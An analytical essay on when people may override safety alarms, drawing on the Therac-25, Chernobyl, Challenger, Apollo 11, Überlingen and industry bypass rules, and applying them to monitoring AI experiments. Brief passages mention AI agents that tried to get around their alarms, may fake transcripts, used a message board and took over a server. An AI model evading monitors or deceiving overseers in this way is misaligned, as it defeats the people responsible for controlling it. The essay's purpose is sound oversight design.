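In June, OpenAI's responders investigated an alarming signal and advised that the test could continue. People who run dangerous machines often face that kind of decision, and investigators have studied a few cases much more closely than any outsider has studied OpenAI's. People died after staff kept using a radiation machine despite its error messages, continued a nuclear reactor test after departing from its plan, and launched a space shuttle against engineers' advice. During the first Moon landing, flight controllers rightly continued despite a series of computer alarms.

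### The Therac-25 and its "proceed" key

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. The machine could aim a beam of electrons at shallow tumours or convert the electrons into X-rays to reach deeper ones. The X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the equipment in the beam's path greatly weakened it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

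On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off in such cases. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, as Leveson and Turner explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently ignored programming errors. Eleven Therac-25s went into use, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses.

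When the software detected a fault, it could stop treatment in two ways. After a "suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "pause", the operator could press the P key, for "proceed", to resume treatment with the same settings. The machine allowed this up to five times before it required a reset. Some error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain.

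Faults were very common. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 on some days, all attributed to doses that were too low. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions because most did not affect patient safety. Her training had also led her to believe that an overdose was virtually impossible.

The operators had alarm fatigue, but they had also drawn a sensible conclusion from experience. Suppose a clinic had 20 pauses a day (an invented figure), or about 5,000 in a working year, and one of those 5,000 was dangerous. An operator who always pressed P would be right 99.98% of the time, but she could not tell which pause was dangerous until a patient was hurt.

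In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to proceed, and kept doing so each time the machine paused. After the fifth pause, the machine required a reset, and a technician found nothing wrong with it. AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads of radiation, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. She died of her cancer that November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a hip replacement had she lived.

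The following March, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, quickly changed it to "e" for electron, and turned on the beam. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". An AECL technician later testified that this code meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The screen showed about 3% of the prescribed dose, so an underdose seemed much more likely, and the operator pressed P. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam came on again. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died of complications five months later.

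The beam had overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose, so the screen showed a tiny dose instead of a huge overdose. The operator checked the dose before she continued, but the reading came from the equipment that had failed. A responder faces the same danger when checking an alert against a transcript that the agent may have faked.

Three weeks later, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient and saw Malfunction 54 again. This time the intercom was working, so she heard the patient moaning and went to him without pressing P, but the first exposure was enough to kill him. Pressing P therefore did not cause the overdoses, though it could make them worse. In the last accident, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, each exposure delivered an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 rads, and the operator probably doubled the total by pressing P.

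An interlock, unlike better operator training, could have prevented the first exposure. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that led to the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, new students triggered the error on a Therac-20 by editing the settings in unusual ways, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. A physicist there noticed that fuses blew whenever new students used the machine, and he eventually traced this to the error.

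### Warnings that the manufacturer dismissed

AECL had much more information than any operator, but it also dismissed warnings. It attributed the Hamilton overdose to a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In early 1986, staff at Yakima asked AECL about a patient's strange burns. AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, even though it had sent an engineer to investigate the Hamilton injury six months earlier. A Yakima physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement in safety was one reason the staff had not believed an overdose had caused the burns.

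In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL, which made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment instead of pausing it. AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could press P to resume a paused treatment, from five to three. Such a limit does little good if the operator learns nothing new between presses.

Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler hospital, did the most to uncover the danger. After the second accident, he took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to reconstruct what she had typed. They found that the overdose occurred when someone edited the settings within about eight seconds. Hager had to practice to type fast enough, and AECL's engineers at first could not reproduce the fault because they typed too slowly.

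As an immediate remedy, AECL wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. Without an explanation, hospitals were likely to treat the instruction as a nuisance, as operators had treated the unexplained codes.

After the last Yakima accident, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The final repair plan removed the easy override. Any dose-related interruption would suspend treatment, and the operator would have to enter all the settings again. AECL also added meaningful error messages. A new circuit, independent of the software, would cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, so a patient's life no longer depended on the operator's judgement.

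### What the rules allowed at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine cut off from steam would keep spinning long enough to power some of the cooling pumps. The reactor exploded during the test, and about 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months.

That August, Soviet experts told an international meeting that the main cause was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely accepted this, but revised its view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), which drew on new Soviet investigations. Some of the actions described as violations had not broken any rule.

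| Safeguard or limit | What staff did | Whether the rules allowed it | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Blocked it | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval, though a Soviet commission found that it broke another rule | None |
| Automatic shutdown if both turbines stopped | Switched it off | Yes, and at low power the rules required it | Leaving it on might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
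| Automatic shutdown if water in the steam drums ran low | Left it on a less sensitive setting | No | None |
| Planned test power of 700 megawatts | Ran the test at about 200 | No rule forbade it, but it departed from the test plan | Made the reactor less stable |
| Minimum reactivity margin of 15 rods | Ran with about 8 | No | Probably decisive |

Control rods slow the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. The reactivity margin measures how much of that slowing effect is already in use inside the core, expressed as a number of standard rods. The rules required staff to shut the reactor down immediately if the margin fell to 15. Investigators calculated after the accident that it had been about 8 just before the test.

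Staff had no convenient way to know this. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes, and became unreliable that night. There was no alarm to override, and no automatic system stopped the reactor when the margin was too low. The operators also believed the limit was there to keep the power even across the core, and did not know that breaking it could make the whole reactor unstable. The operator broke an important rule, but the IAEA's advisers think he probably didn't know the margin during the critical part of the test.

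The clearest human override that night was the decision to run the test at the wrong power. At 00:28 the power fell unexpectedly to about 30 megawatts, and investigators could not establish why. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was also building up in the reactor, so staff had to withdraw more control rods to raise the power again. They could raise it only to about 200 megawatts, but ran the test anyway.

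This probably seemed reasonable, because the instruments showed fairly steady conditions, no rule set a minimum power, and lower power sounds safer than higher power. In this design, low power turned out to be the most dangerous condition, and the designers had never analysed it. But the staff knew that the reactor was in a very different state from the one in the test plan. The advisers criticised them most strongly for changing the plan on the spot without having anyone assess the change.

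### An emergency stop that made things worse

At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The Soviet commission whose report the IAEA reprinted could not establish why. The button drove the control rods down into the core, which should have stopped the reaction. But most rods had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. As a fully withdrawn rod began to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there briefly sped up.

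This would have mattered little if only a few rods had been fully withdrawn, but that night almost all of them were, and they needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. Later calculations suggest that the reactor's power rose to tens of times its earlier level in about five seconds. The advisers are not certain what started the surge, but they believe the rods probably contributed decisively to it.

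Engineers had discovered the problem in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which used the same type of reactor. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised to change the design but never did. Restrictions on withdrawing the rods completely were also never introduced. The Soviet commission thought that by about 00:30, almost an hour before the test began, it might already have been impossible to use the emergency shutdown without damaging the core.

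At Chernobyl, the decision to continue put the reactor into a state in which shutting it down was dangerous. People often feel able to continue after a warning because they assume they can stop later, so a stopping system should be tested under the conditions the experiment could reach, as well as normal ones.

The 1992 report shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design and the Soviet system of regulation, but still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". It also criticised some actions that the rules permitted. The chief engineer had authorised staff to block the emergency cooling for the test, but the test was delayed, and the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours with the cooling still blocked. Permission to bypass a safeguard for a test should therefore expire if the test does not start on time.

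Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, had supervised the test and thought the revision was still inaccurate. His paper *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995) disputed that a high flow of water had caused boiling at the bottom of the core and made the reactor unstable. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design. But the Soviet officials who blamed the operators in 1986 represented the state that designed, built and regulated the reactor, and much of their account turned out to be wrong. The first explanation of an override should therefore not come only from people whose own decisions are in question.

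At the time of the Chernobyl accident, staff could disable some safety systems by connecting a wire between two accessible terminals. The Soviet authorities afterwards barred staff from bypassing the emergency protection while a reactor was at power, and introduced a system that required two keys to bypass it. They also made the emergency shutdown faster and the reactors more stable.

### The advice not to launch Challenger

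On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber and let hot gas escape. They recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately and withdrew it, although their engineers still objected.

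Challenger launched at about 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the disaster to failed seals in a joint of the right booster.

The evidence that night was less clear than it looks now. Hot gas had leaked past a seal on the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, but also on a flight at 75°F, so the Marshall managers argued that the data did not show that cold was the cause. Each joint also had a second O-ring as a backup, and earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals.

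The people in the discussion concentrated on flights with seal damage and paid too little attention to those without it. The commission later compared both kinds and found damage on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. Someone could have made this comparison before the launch. A responder can make the same mistake by comparing an alert only with previous incidents and not also with runs in which nothing went wrong.

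### Who had to prove what

Before a shuttle flight, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, testified that in the discussion before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, said much the same. Lund had at first supported his engineers, but changed his position after a senior executive told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

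No shuttle had flown in such cold, so the engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, and nobody could have proved that they would hold. If the data were consistent with any chance of disaster between 1 in 100 and 1 in 3 (invented figures), they would not be enough to prove the launch either safe or unsafe. The decision therefore depended on which side had to provide the proof.

People can easily reverse the burden of proof without noticing. In the hacking test, the director might ask the responder, "Can you show me that it's a real breach?" That means the test will continue if the evidence is unclear, even though the question sounds like a request for evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule avoids this for its most severe alerts.

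The burden of proof should depend partly on the consequences of a delay. Waiting for warmer weather would have been expensive and embarrassing for NASA, which had already postponed the flight, but nobody's life depended on launching that morning. Seven lives were at stake in the launch, so a fairly small chance of failure justified waiting.

### The officials who never heard of the dispute

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the senior officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the contractor Thiokol's written recommendation against launching, its engineers' continuing opposition, or the recent problems with the O-rings. They also didn't clearly understand a warning about ice on the launch pad from Rockwell, another contractor. Jesse Moore, who headed NASA's spaceflight office, and Arnold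 Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, recounts how managers there and at Thiokol rejected calls to delay the Challenger launch. They treated the dispute as settled at their level, so the officials above them learned of the decision but not the disagreement. Teitel, writing for History.com, adds that the flight-readiness documents did not mention concerns about the O-rings. Investigators learned of the discussion only because Allan McDonald, Thiokol's most senior representative at the launch site, told them about it, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

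The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. This is plausible but impossible to test, and after the disaster the officials had a strong reason to say they would have stopped. Similarly, OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board in early July, when they treated the takeover of a server as a repair job.

### How damage became normal

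The Rogers Commission also examined decisions made before the eve of the launch. It concluded that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. As the problems grew worse, NASA minimised them in its briefings and reports. According to the commission, people with enough information to act made bad decisions and did not tell their superiors.

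Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who had studied corporate misconduct, expected to find it in the Challenger case too. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Engineers had expected the seals to suffer no damage. When they found some, they analysed it, judged there was still enough margin, and approved the next flight. The shuttle returned safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis. When slightly worse damage appeared on a later flight, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

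Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Each step can look reasonable to the people taking it, and they may document it openly. But if a team accepts damage 20% worse than the last accepted case, and does so ten times, it ends up accepting damage about six times as bad as the first case, perhaps without anyone ever approving an increase that large.

The two accounts agree on many facts but suggest different remedies. If the main failure was that managers withheld the engineers' objection from top officials, a direct route between the two groups might have saved the crew. If Vaughan is right, those officials might have asked the same questions as the Marshall managers, found the data inconclusive, and launched anyway. Her account seems to explain better why NASA kept flying with damaged seals for years, while the commission's seems to fit the night before the launch better,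 because a written recommendation not to launch was a much clearer warning than another damaged seal.

An AI company could guard against both failures by sending unresolved objections, and the reasons for them, to whoever approves the run, and by comparing each new alert with the original safety limit as well as the last alert that staff accepted. By that standard, the second discovery of OpenAI's agents using a message board should have caused more concern than the first.

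### The Apollo 11 alarms

On 20 July 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were about seven and a half minutes from landing on the Moon when their computer displayed alarm 1202. They had not seen it in training, according to *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms, Dies*. Armstrong asked mission control in Houston for an explanation. Michael Collins, in orbit above them, looked for the code in his checklist, but Houston told the crew to continue before he found it, as he recalls in Purdue University's *Stephen Bales, 26 year old Guido for Apollo 11*.

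The alarm was real, because the computer had more work than it could handle. Monash Lens' *Koos control* explains that a 1202 meant the computer could not start a new program, and that a closely related alarm, 1201, meant it had run out of memory for its calculations. But the computer kept running the programs that the landing depended on.

Steve Bales, the guidance controller, could answer quickly because he had recently got a similar question wrong. On 5 July, eleven days before the launch, the simulation supervisor Richard Koos triggered a program alarm during a practice landing. Bales could not work out what it meant and aborted. Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* reports that Koos reprimanded Bales and the flight director, Gene Kranz, for aborting unnecessarily. The next day, Koos put the team through four more hours of training on alarms.

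Kranz then told the controllers to prepare a response to every program alarm. In *Apollo 11*, Bales recalls that there were about 40. Most were harmless, and about 10 required judgement. Jack Garman, a young engineer who supported Bales, wrote notes on these, which *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call* describes as a cheat sheet. Their advice was, in effect, to proceed if the alarm did not occur too often and nothing else seemed wrong.

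During the real landing, the alarm appeared 316 seconds into the descent and again 40 seconds later. Bales remembers having only 10 to 15 seconds to respond. That was too little time to work out how the computer handled an overload, but enough to check two conditions the team had already chosen. More alarms followed, and the controllers told the crew to continue each time.

Bales still had to judge whether to abort. The same notes would have supported an abort if the alarms had come too often or if other data, which he could check, had shown a problem with the spacecraft. An abort close to the Moon's surface would have been dangerous, so stopping was not the obviously safe choice.

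### What separates a good override from a bad one

The outcome of one override is a poor guide to whether it was a good decision. The Apollo decision would have been sound even if the landing had later failed for some other reason, and a Therac operator who pressed P and harmed nobody had still continued without knowing what the fault was. The people who continued differed much more in what they knew and could check than in how their decisions turned out.

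| | Therac-25 | Chernobyl | Challenger | Apollo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did they understand the danger? | No | Only partly | Engineers and managers disagreed | Yes |
| Could they check it independently? | Barely | Barely | There were few data on cold launches | Yes |
| Were there conditions for continuing? | A maximum number of attempts | A test plan, which staff changed on the spot | A temperature limit, which managers withdrew | Yes, in Garman's notes |
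| What would stopping have cost? | A delayed treatment | A postponed test | A postponed launch | A risky abort |

Setting the conditions beforehand gave the controllers time to think and prevented them from adjusting the conditions on the day to suit the result they wanted. But such conditions are of little use if the people applying them don't understand what the system is doing. The Therac-25 also had a limit on repeated attempts, but its operators had no explanation of the faults and no reliable measurement of the dose.

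The Apollo controllers also had to choose between two dangers, whereas in the other cases stopping would have caused delay and expense. Pausing an AI evaluation usually resembles postponing a launch more than aborting a Moon landing. A director who cites Apollo 11 as a reason to continue should therefore first explain what danger a pause would create.

These cases can't show how often overrides are right. People still study them because three ended in disaster and the other was a historic success. Nobody investigated the thousands of routine overrides, including nearly all the times operators pressed P.

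The comparison with AI experiments also has limits. Garman could list 40 alarms because people had designed the computer and given each code a fixed meaning. Nobody can list everything an AI agent might do, and an alert such as "possible sandbox breach" can cover many events. OpenAI's agents have also tried to get around their alarms, which a landing computer does not do. Garman's check that an alarm does not occur too often is therefore less reassuring for an agent.

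However, the older machines were less predictable than they seem in hindsight. AECL did not know about its software errors, and engineers struggled to reproduce them. The Chernobyl operators did not know that their emergency stop could speed up the reaction. In both cases, the operators faced a failure that nobody had explained to them, as responders at AI companies usually do.

Such a company can still rehearse with planted alerts and use the mistakes to list what its responders would need to check before continuing. Some alerts will not be on any list. Bales did not know what the alarm meant when he called the abort in the simulation. The abort was unnecessary, but the team lost only an afternoon and suffered some embarrassment. When a pause does so little harm, stopping for an unfamiliar alert is a sensible policy, and the team can add the alert to its list before the next run.

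## Rules by which other industries permit an override

The Apollo 11 controllers wrote their own conditions for continuing after an alarm, but in other fields regulators and standards bodies have written them for a whole industry. Chemical plants, nuclear plants, airliners, clinical trials and NASA all have rules on who may override a safeguard or a warning, for what reason and for how long. Most also specify what protection must replace the overridden one and who must be told.

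### Bypass permits in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, in which sensors, a controller and valves shut equipment down if, for example, the pressure in a tank gets too high. Technicians sometimes need to test or repair a sensor while the plant is running, so they bypass it to avoid triggering a shutdown. Until they remove the bypass, the sensor can't trigger a necessary shutdown either.

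IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, requires engineers to plan for bypasses when they specify the system. Kenexis, a consultancy with a podcast about the standard, places the bypass requirements in clause 10.3.2, alongside those for starting and restarting the system. According to Instrumentation Tools, a website for control engineers, staff must have written procedures for bypasses, control each one administratively and clear it afterwards. Kenexis adds that a bypass needs a time limit and compensating measures, temporary protections that make up for the bypassed one.

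A rough calculation with invented figures shows why the time limit matters. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 100. The chance of an explosion is then about 0.1% a year. If staff bypass the system for a week, the chance of an explosion that week is about 0.19%, almost two years' worth of the usual risk. If a technician watches the gauge and catches nine dangerous rises in ten, the risk for that week falls to about ten weeks' worth.

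The technician may not be that reliable. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and someone watching a steady gauge for a week could easily do as badly. A plant should test any compensating measure that depends on a person's attention before relying on it.

*Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024), a guide from the British trade association BFPA, calls for workers to obtain authorisation before they disable or override safety equipment. Its list of safety-critical equipment includes alarms and monitoring equipment as well as guards and interlocks. Under a permit system, a director who wanted to mute a monitor until morning would need authorisation and a substitute protection, such as cutting the sandbox's outgoing connections. The monitor would come back on at a fixed time, even if the test was still running.

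### The nuclear emergency clause

Each US nuclear plant has a licence with technical specifications, which set operating limits and the steps staff must take if equipment fails. In the early 1980s, the regulations did not allow a plant to depart from these under any circumstances. During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, staff needed to close off tanks connected to the reactor to keep nitrogen out of the core, but the specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the situation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also found that plants were reluctant to break their licences even in an emergency, so the NRC (1982) proposed an exception.

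The exception is now section 50.54(x) of the federal nuclear regulations. *Facility licensee requirements*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), contains a very similar clause for plants licensed under newer rules. A plant may take "reasonable action" that departs from its licence in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and no adequate action within the licence is "immediately apparent". Staff therefore don't have to prove that no lawful alternative exists, which could take too long in an emergency.

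A senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. Commissioner Gilinsky supported this minimum in 1982 because he believed ordinary reactor operators were not trained in the reasons behind the specifications. Chernobyl illustrated his point four years later, as the operators there misunderstood the purpose of the reactivity margin.

The NRC decided not to require plants to get its agreement before using the clause. It argued that this would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and perhaps to NRC staff on site who were not qualified to judge the action. The plant has to report the departure by telephone, beforehand if there is time. The newer rules require a report as soon as practical and within an hour, according to eCFR. The NRC expected plants to use the clause rarely and planned to review each use carefully. It would penalise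 a plant only if the action had been unreasonable in the circumstances, so a sensible decision that turned out badly was unlikely to bring a penalty.

Under the NRC's draft notice *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the decision passes up the chain of command when someone more senior is available, and that person needs neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement. This avoids confusion about who is in charge, but it weakens Gilinsky's reason for the rule, because an executive may know less about the specifications than the operator. An industry template approved in 2004 required both people to agree, and the NRC left plants free to require this.

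### Keeping a reactor running past its limit

The emergency clause does not help a company that only wants to keep its plant producing electricity. Suppose a pump breaks, the specifications allow 72 hours for the repair, and the company needs 96. If there is no time to amend the licence, the company must shut the plant down or ask the regulator to temporarily not enforce the limit.

The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019) sets out when the regulator may agree to a request. The problem must be one the plant could not reasonably have avoided, and the plant must take compensatory measures so that there is no net increase in risk. The NRC may still refuse. It considers such requests because shutting down has its own risks. In its view, a reactor is safest when it is either shut down or running at power, and changing from one to the other can make an accident more likely.

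One of the measures the NRC uses is the added chance of damage to the reactor core:

added chance = (*f*₁ − *f*₀) × *t*

Here *f*₁ is the expected frequency of core damage with the equipment out of service, *f*₀ is the normal frequency, and *t* is the length of the exception. If the frequency rose from one in 100,000 a year to one in 10,000 a year for three days (invented figures), the added chance of core damage would be about one in 1.35 million. The plant's operators can then compare this with the risk of shutting down. An AI company could use the same formula for a weakened sandbox, but its estimate of *f*₁ would be much closer to a guess, since there have been few escapes to learn from.

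Nuclear plants also have a rule for experiments. eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* lets a plant run, without asking the NRC, a test that its safety analysis doesn't describe, if the test requires no change to the technical specifications and passes eight checks. A test fails if, for example, it would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident the plant has already analysed, or could cause a different type of accident. The plant must write down why the test passes and keep the record for five years.

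The Chernobyl staff made no such assessment before they ran their test at the wrong power. The check for a different type of accident would be useful in AI experiments too. If a director gives agents a new tool halfway through a run, the safety case may not cover what the agents could do with it.

### Airliners and the Überlingen collision

Most airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects other aircraft by radio. If two aircraft are about to come dangerously close, their systems coordinate and issue instructions, called resolution advisories, for one crew to climb and the other to descend. The air traffic controller may not know about these advisories and may be giving the crews different instructions.

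This happened on 1 July 2002 near Überlingen in southern Germany, where a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were flying towards each other at 36,000 feet. The passenger crew received an advisory to climb and an order from the controller to descend at almost the same time, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). They followed the controller, while the cargo crew followed their own advisory to descend, so both planes were descending when they collided. All 71 people on board died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator.

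The passenger crew had noticed the contradiction. In the BFU timeline of the last minute, one of them points out that the system said "climb", and another says that the controller is guiding them down. If the passenger jet had climbed while the cargo plane descended, they would have missed each other. The controller's order might also have worked if the cargo plane had stayed level. They collided because both planes descended, the cargo crew following its collision-avoidance system and the passenger crew following the controller.

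The rules at the time didn't clearly settle whether a crew should follow TCAS or the air traffic controller. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that the guide for pilots described TCAS as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller had priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the international rules were ambiguous, which had led national regulators and equipment manufacturers to interpret them differently. The investigators criticised Skyguide, the controller's Swiss employer, most widely, and the company accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly.

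The BFU concluded that the only acceptable procedure was for the crew to follow the advisory without delay and report the manoeuvre to the controller. Discussing it with the controller or checking other instruments first could use up the time left to avoid a collision. The BFU also argued that the system makes sense only if crews worldwide comply with it. An advisory can require the crew to break other rules, including the controller's instructions on altitude, because the system is "a last line of defence", in the BFU's words as quoted by FlightGlobal.

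In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation rules, gave collision-avoidance advisories priority over controllers' instructions, according to MiGFlug. A pilot may still depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. Investigators had seen the problem before Überlingen, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in 2001. Japan asked ICAO for the same change in its report on that incident, which came out eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

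Not every crew has followed the rule, even though it is clear. In a forum post, Squawk7777 (2013) reproduced a summary of a Swiss investigation into an incident near Bern in June 2011. One crew followed its advisory at first, then switched to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

The case for ranking conflicting instructions in advance applies to AI monitors as well as to TCAS. An engineer who receives a halt recommendation from a monitor and an order to continue from the director should not have to work out at that moment which has priority. But Überlingen does not show that people should always obey a machine. TCAS gives a simple instruction about a narrow problem, and crews have only seconds to act, whereas a monitor's alert can cover almost anything an agent does.

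### Committees that watch clinical trials

In many drug trials, the patients and the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, don't know who is receiving the drug, because knowing could bias the results. Someone still has to check whether the drug is killing people, so a data monitoring committee of outside experts examines the results for each group during the trial and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

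The US drug regulator, the FDA, strongly recommends a data monitoring committee for trials in which patients are at risk of death or serious illness, according to its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). FDA regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent. The FDA also says that stopping a trial for harm usually takes less proof than stopping it because the drug works. The committee should still see the evidence of benefit, since a side effect that would be unacceptable in a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug.

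A clinical trial's data monitoring committee can recommend stopping the trial but can't stop it. The European Medicines Agency states in *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020) that the committee's recommendations are not binding, because the sponsor has ultimate responsibility for the trial. A sponsor that continues against the committee's advice should justify and document the decision. If the advice was to stop, the agency strongly advises the sponsor to notify it and the ethics committees.

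The European Medicines Agency describes steps for a committee that is considering whether to recommend stopping a trial. The committee should consult outside experts, and the trial may stop recruiting patients in the meantime. If the sponsor's representative disagrees with the recommendation, the two sides should try to reconcile their views. If they can't, they can hold a closed meeting with the experts and with managers who are senior enough to decide but independent of the trial. If that fails too, the committee may see no choice but to ask the regulator or an ethics committee to stop the trial.

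Argos Therapeutics, a biotechnology company in North Carolina, continued testing a personalised immunotherapy for advanced kidney cancer after the monitoring committee recommended ending the trial. Citeline's *Argos Not Stopping Cancer Vaccine Study Despite Futility* reports that an interim review had found lower median survival among the treated patients than in the comparison group. Argos argued that the trial's design was not ideal for showing a benefit that might appear only later. It explained its decision to investors and planned to discuss it with the FDA, though analysts were sceptical.

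The argument could have been right, since a treatment that works slowly can look useless halfway through a trial. But Argos, unlike the committee, had an obvious commercial interest in believing it. Argos had to explain its reasons to investors and the regulator, so outsiders could assess them while the trial was still running. No comparable explanation exists for the advice that OpenAI's staff gave in June 2026.

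An independent committee can also lack knowledge it needs. The European Medicines Agency accepts that in early trials, much of the expertise on a new drug may exist only inside the company. The company can then include internal members on its safety review committee, as long as there are enough independent members that the people developing the drug don't make the decisions alone. An AI company with an unfamiliar model is in much the same position.

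### NASA after Columbia

Managers overruled Challenger's engineers in 1986, and a similar failure contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

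In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers of them. Until then, the managers responsible for the shuttle program's cost and schedule could also waive its safety requirements. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Their funding does not depend on the programs they oversee, so a program manager can't punish an unwelcome opinion by cutting their budget.

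NASA's requirements for managing spaceflight programs give staff a way to dissent formally. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the dispute to the next level of management. The dispute can go as high as the head of the agency. The officials who decided to launch Challenger might have learned from such a document that engineers still objected.

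NASA tries to settle these disputes before anyone acts on the decision. A program manager may proceed at risk while a dispute is pending, but must inform the next level of both management and the technical authority. If a decision puts people in danger, the technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who would take the risk, or their representatives, must consent. An AI company could ask its own staff for consent, but it could hardly ask every outsider whom an escaped agent might harm, so someone else would have to represent those outsiders.

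### Overriding for safety or for production

The table below lists the main rules. US nuclear plants have two rows because their operators follow one procedure in an emergency and a very different one when they only want to keep the plant running.

| | Who may override | For what reason | For how long | Replacement protection | Who must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | Staff with authorisation | Mostly testing and repair | Until a set time limit | Compensating measures | Whoever authorises it, beforehand |
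| Nuclear plants in an emergency | A senior operator or a superior | To protect the public | As long as the emergency requires | The action itself must protect the public | The NRC, within an hour at most |
| Nuclear plants that want to keep running | The NRC, at the plant's request | To avoid an unnecessary shutdown | A brief, agreed period | Compensatory measures | The NRC, beforehand |
| Airliners | Pilots, against the controller | To follow a resolution advisory | Until the danger has passed | Coordinated advice to both crews | The controller |
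| Clinical trials | The sponsor, against the committee | Any that it can justify | No set limit | None specified | Regulators and ethics committees |
| NASA | The program manager, during a dispute | The program's interests | Until higher management decides | None specified | The next level of management and technical authority |

A senior operator may break a licence condition to cool a reactor core, and a pilot may ignore a controller to avoid a collision. Both are overriding a rule for safety, and they may act first and explain afterwards because waiting for permission could kill people. A company that wants to run its plant for another day with a broken pump is overriding a rule for production. It must get permission first, because the delay costs it money rather than endangering anyone, and it must replace the protection it has lost.

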